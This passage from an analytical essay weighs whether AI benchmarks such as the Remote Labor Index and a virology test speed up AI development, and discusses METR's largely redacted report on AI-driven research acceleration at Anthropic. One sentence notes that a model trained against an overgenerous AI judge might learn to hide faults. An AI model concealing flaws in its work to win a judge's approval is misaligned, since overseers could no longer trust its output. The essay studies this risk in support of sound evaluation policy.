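The Virology Capabilities Test is third. A program can grade it, and the leading companies have the questions, but its 322 questions cover one narrow field and would do little to improve a model's general ability.

The Remote Labor Index would be the hardest of the four to train on. If a model made eight attempts at each of the 240 projects, and three people each spent 11 minutes judging every attempt, judging a single round would take 1,056 hours. A developer could use an AI judge instead, but CAIS's own AI judge rated work too highly, and a model trained against such a judge might learn to hide faults rather than avoid them.

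This ranking covers only the use of a test in training. Private questions and human judges don't stop companies from competing on a score or investors from reacting to it. The Remote Labor Index is riskier than the virology test on those two routes, because companies would pay for an AI that could do freelance work, while a high virology score mostly suggests that a model needs stronger safeguards. Across all four routes, the virology test probably carries the least risk.

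Keeping the questions private also doesn't stop a developer from copying the idea. CAIS and Scale AI paid an average of $41 for each sample of freelancers' past work. At that price, 10,000 projects would cost $410,000, which is very little for a large AI company. The company would then have its own training set without seeing the private projects, though judging the results would still be expensive.

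Testing can also improve agents. CAIS added a critic to the Remote Labor Index that improved agents' work, and described it publicly. This probably advanced AI capabilities only very slightly, since developers already build agents that check their work, and a weaker setup would have understated what the models could do. CAIS could have published the scores and kept some of the details private, but its results would then have been harder to reproduce.

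### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

In autumn 2026 the AI evaluation group METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks, who held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

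METR explained in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check most of the reasons for METR's assessment. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The missing material includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how much algorithms had improved, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

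Anthropic has kept to this position. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. On 4 December the company refused to give the full report to a committee of the British Parliament. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a letter to the committee's chair, White (2026) gave the same two reasons and accepted that the omissions made METR's work hard to verify.

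This shows that a leading developer believes some information about AI progress can help its rivals move faster, but it is weaker evidence that the belief is true. Anthropic would want to keep valuable research secret even if publishing it had no effect on the overall pace of AI, and nobody outside the company can judge how useful the missing pages would be to a competitor.

The case provides less evidence about benchmarks, but that evidence is mildly reassuring. Anthropic let METR publish the trend in its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, but not the estimates of algorithmic progress. It evidently thought that rivals would learn less from scores than from details of how it had achieved them. A company that learns only that Anthropic has doubled its pace has a reason to use more AI in its own research, but doesn't learn how to do so. However, Anthropic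 also removed intermediate measures, so some kinds of test result may be more useful to rivals than a published index.

They also support Christiano's claim that developers already know more than they could learn from public tests. METR saw data on each stage of training and scores for unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's public report centres on the index, although METR relied more on evidence it could not publish. Without Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic would still have had plenty of ways to tell whether its models were improving.

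Without published benchmarks, outsiders would have had much less evidence about AI progress. METR estimated from the index that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because those companies tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. The measure is imprecise, but it is one of the few pieces of evidence the public can examine.

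Public benchmarks also give poor warning if outsiders can run them only on released models. Mowshowitz observes that someone who saw only public models could treat a jump in scores as a one-off and argue that the underlying rate of progress had not changed. Scores for Anthropic's unreleased models made that argument much harder to defend. The benefit to governments therefore depends on companies sharing internal scores as well as on someone publishing a good test.

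Anthropic's own summaries are not a full substitute. Brinsa notes that in August Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

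METR guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the recent speed-up by October, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Public benchmarks therefore probably caused little of the 2026 speed-up directly. They could have contributed indirectly if tests such as MATH helped developers build the models that now do the research.

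Amodei also blames AI's growing ability to build its successors, along with companies' commercial incentives to take risks. He wants companies to slow down and has proposed a legal speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. To enforce it, regulators would have to measure how fast models improve, but they would not need public questions, since evaluators inside the companies could use private ones.

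### How much acceleration is likely

MATH probably sped up research on reasoning models, though by no more than the year or two another group would have needed to build a substitute. That was still a large externality for one dataset, and CAIS's later rule, read strictly, would have counted against releasing the training split.

Humanity's Last Exam is more likely to have a small effect on the race than none. It gives developers a prominent target and some usable training data, but they already wanted models with expert knowledge and had their own tests for it. The virology test probably has a negligible effect on general progress, and its benefit is the clearest of the four benchmarks.

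The Remote Labor Index is the hardest to judge. It is almost useless for direct training, but a rise in scores from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months could persuade investors or employers to spend more on AI. If that effect is large, most of the harm from CAIS's current work comes from publishing the scores, and keeping the projects private does little to reduce it. Nobody has measured the effect, and the scores are also among the best public evidence of how quickly AI is learning to do people's jobs. On balance, CAIS is probably right to publish them, but this judgement is much less certain than the one about MATH.
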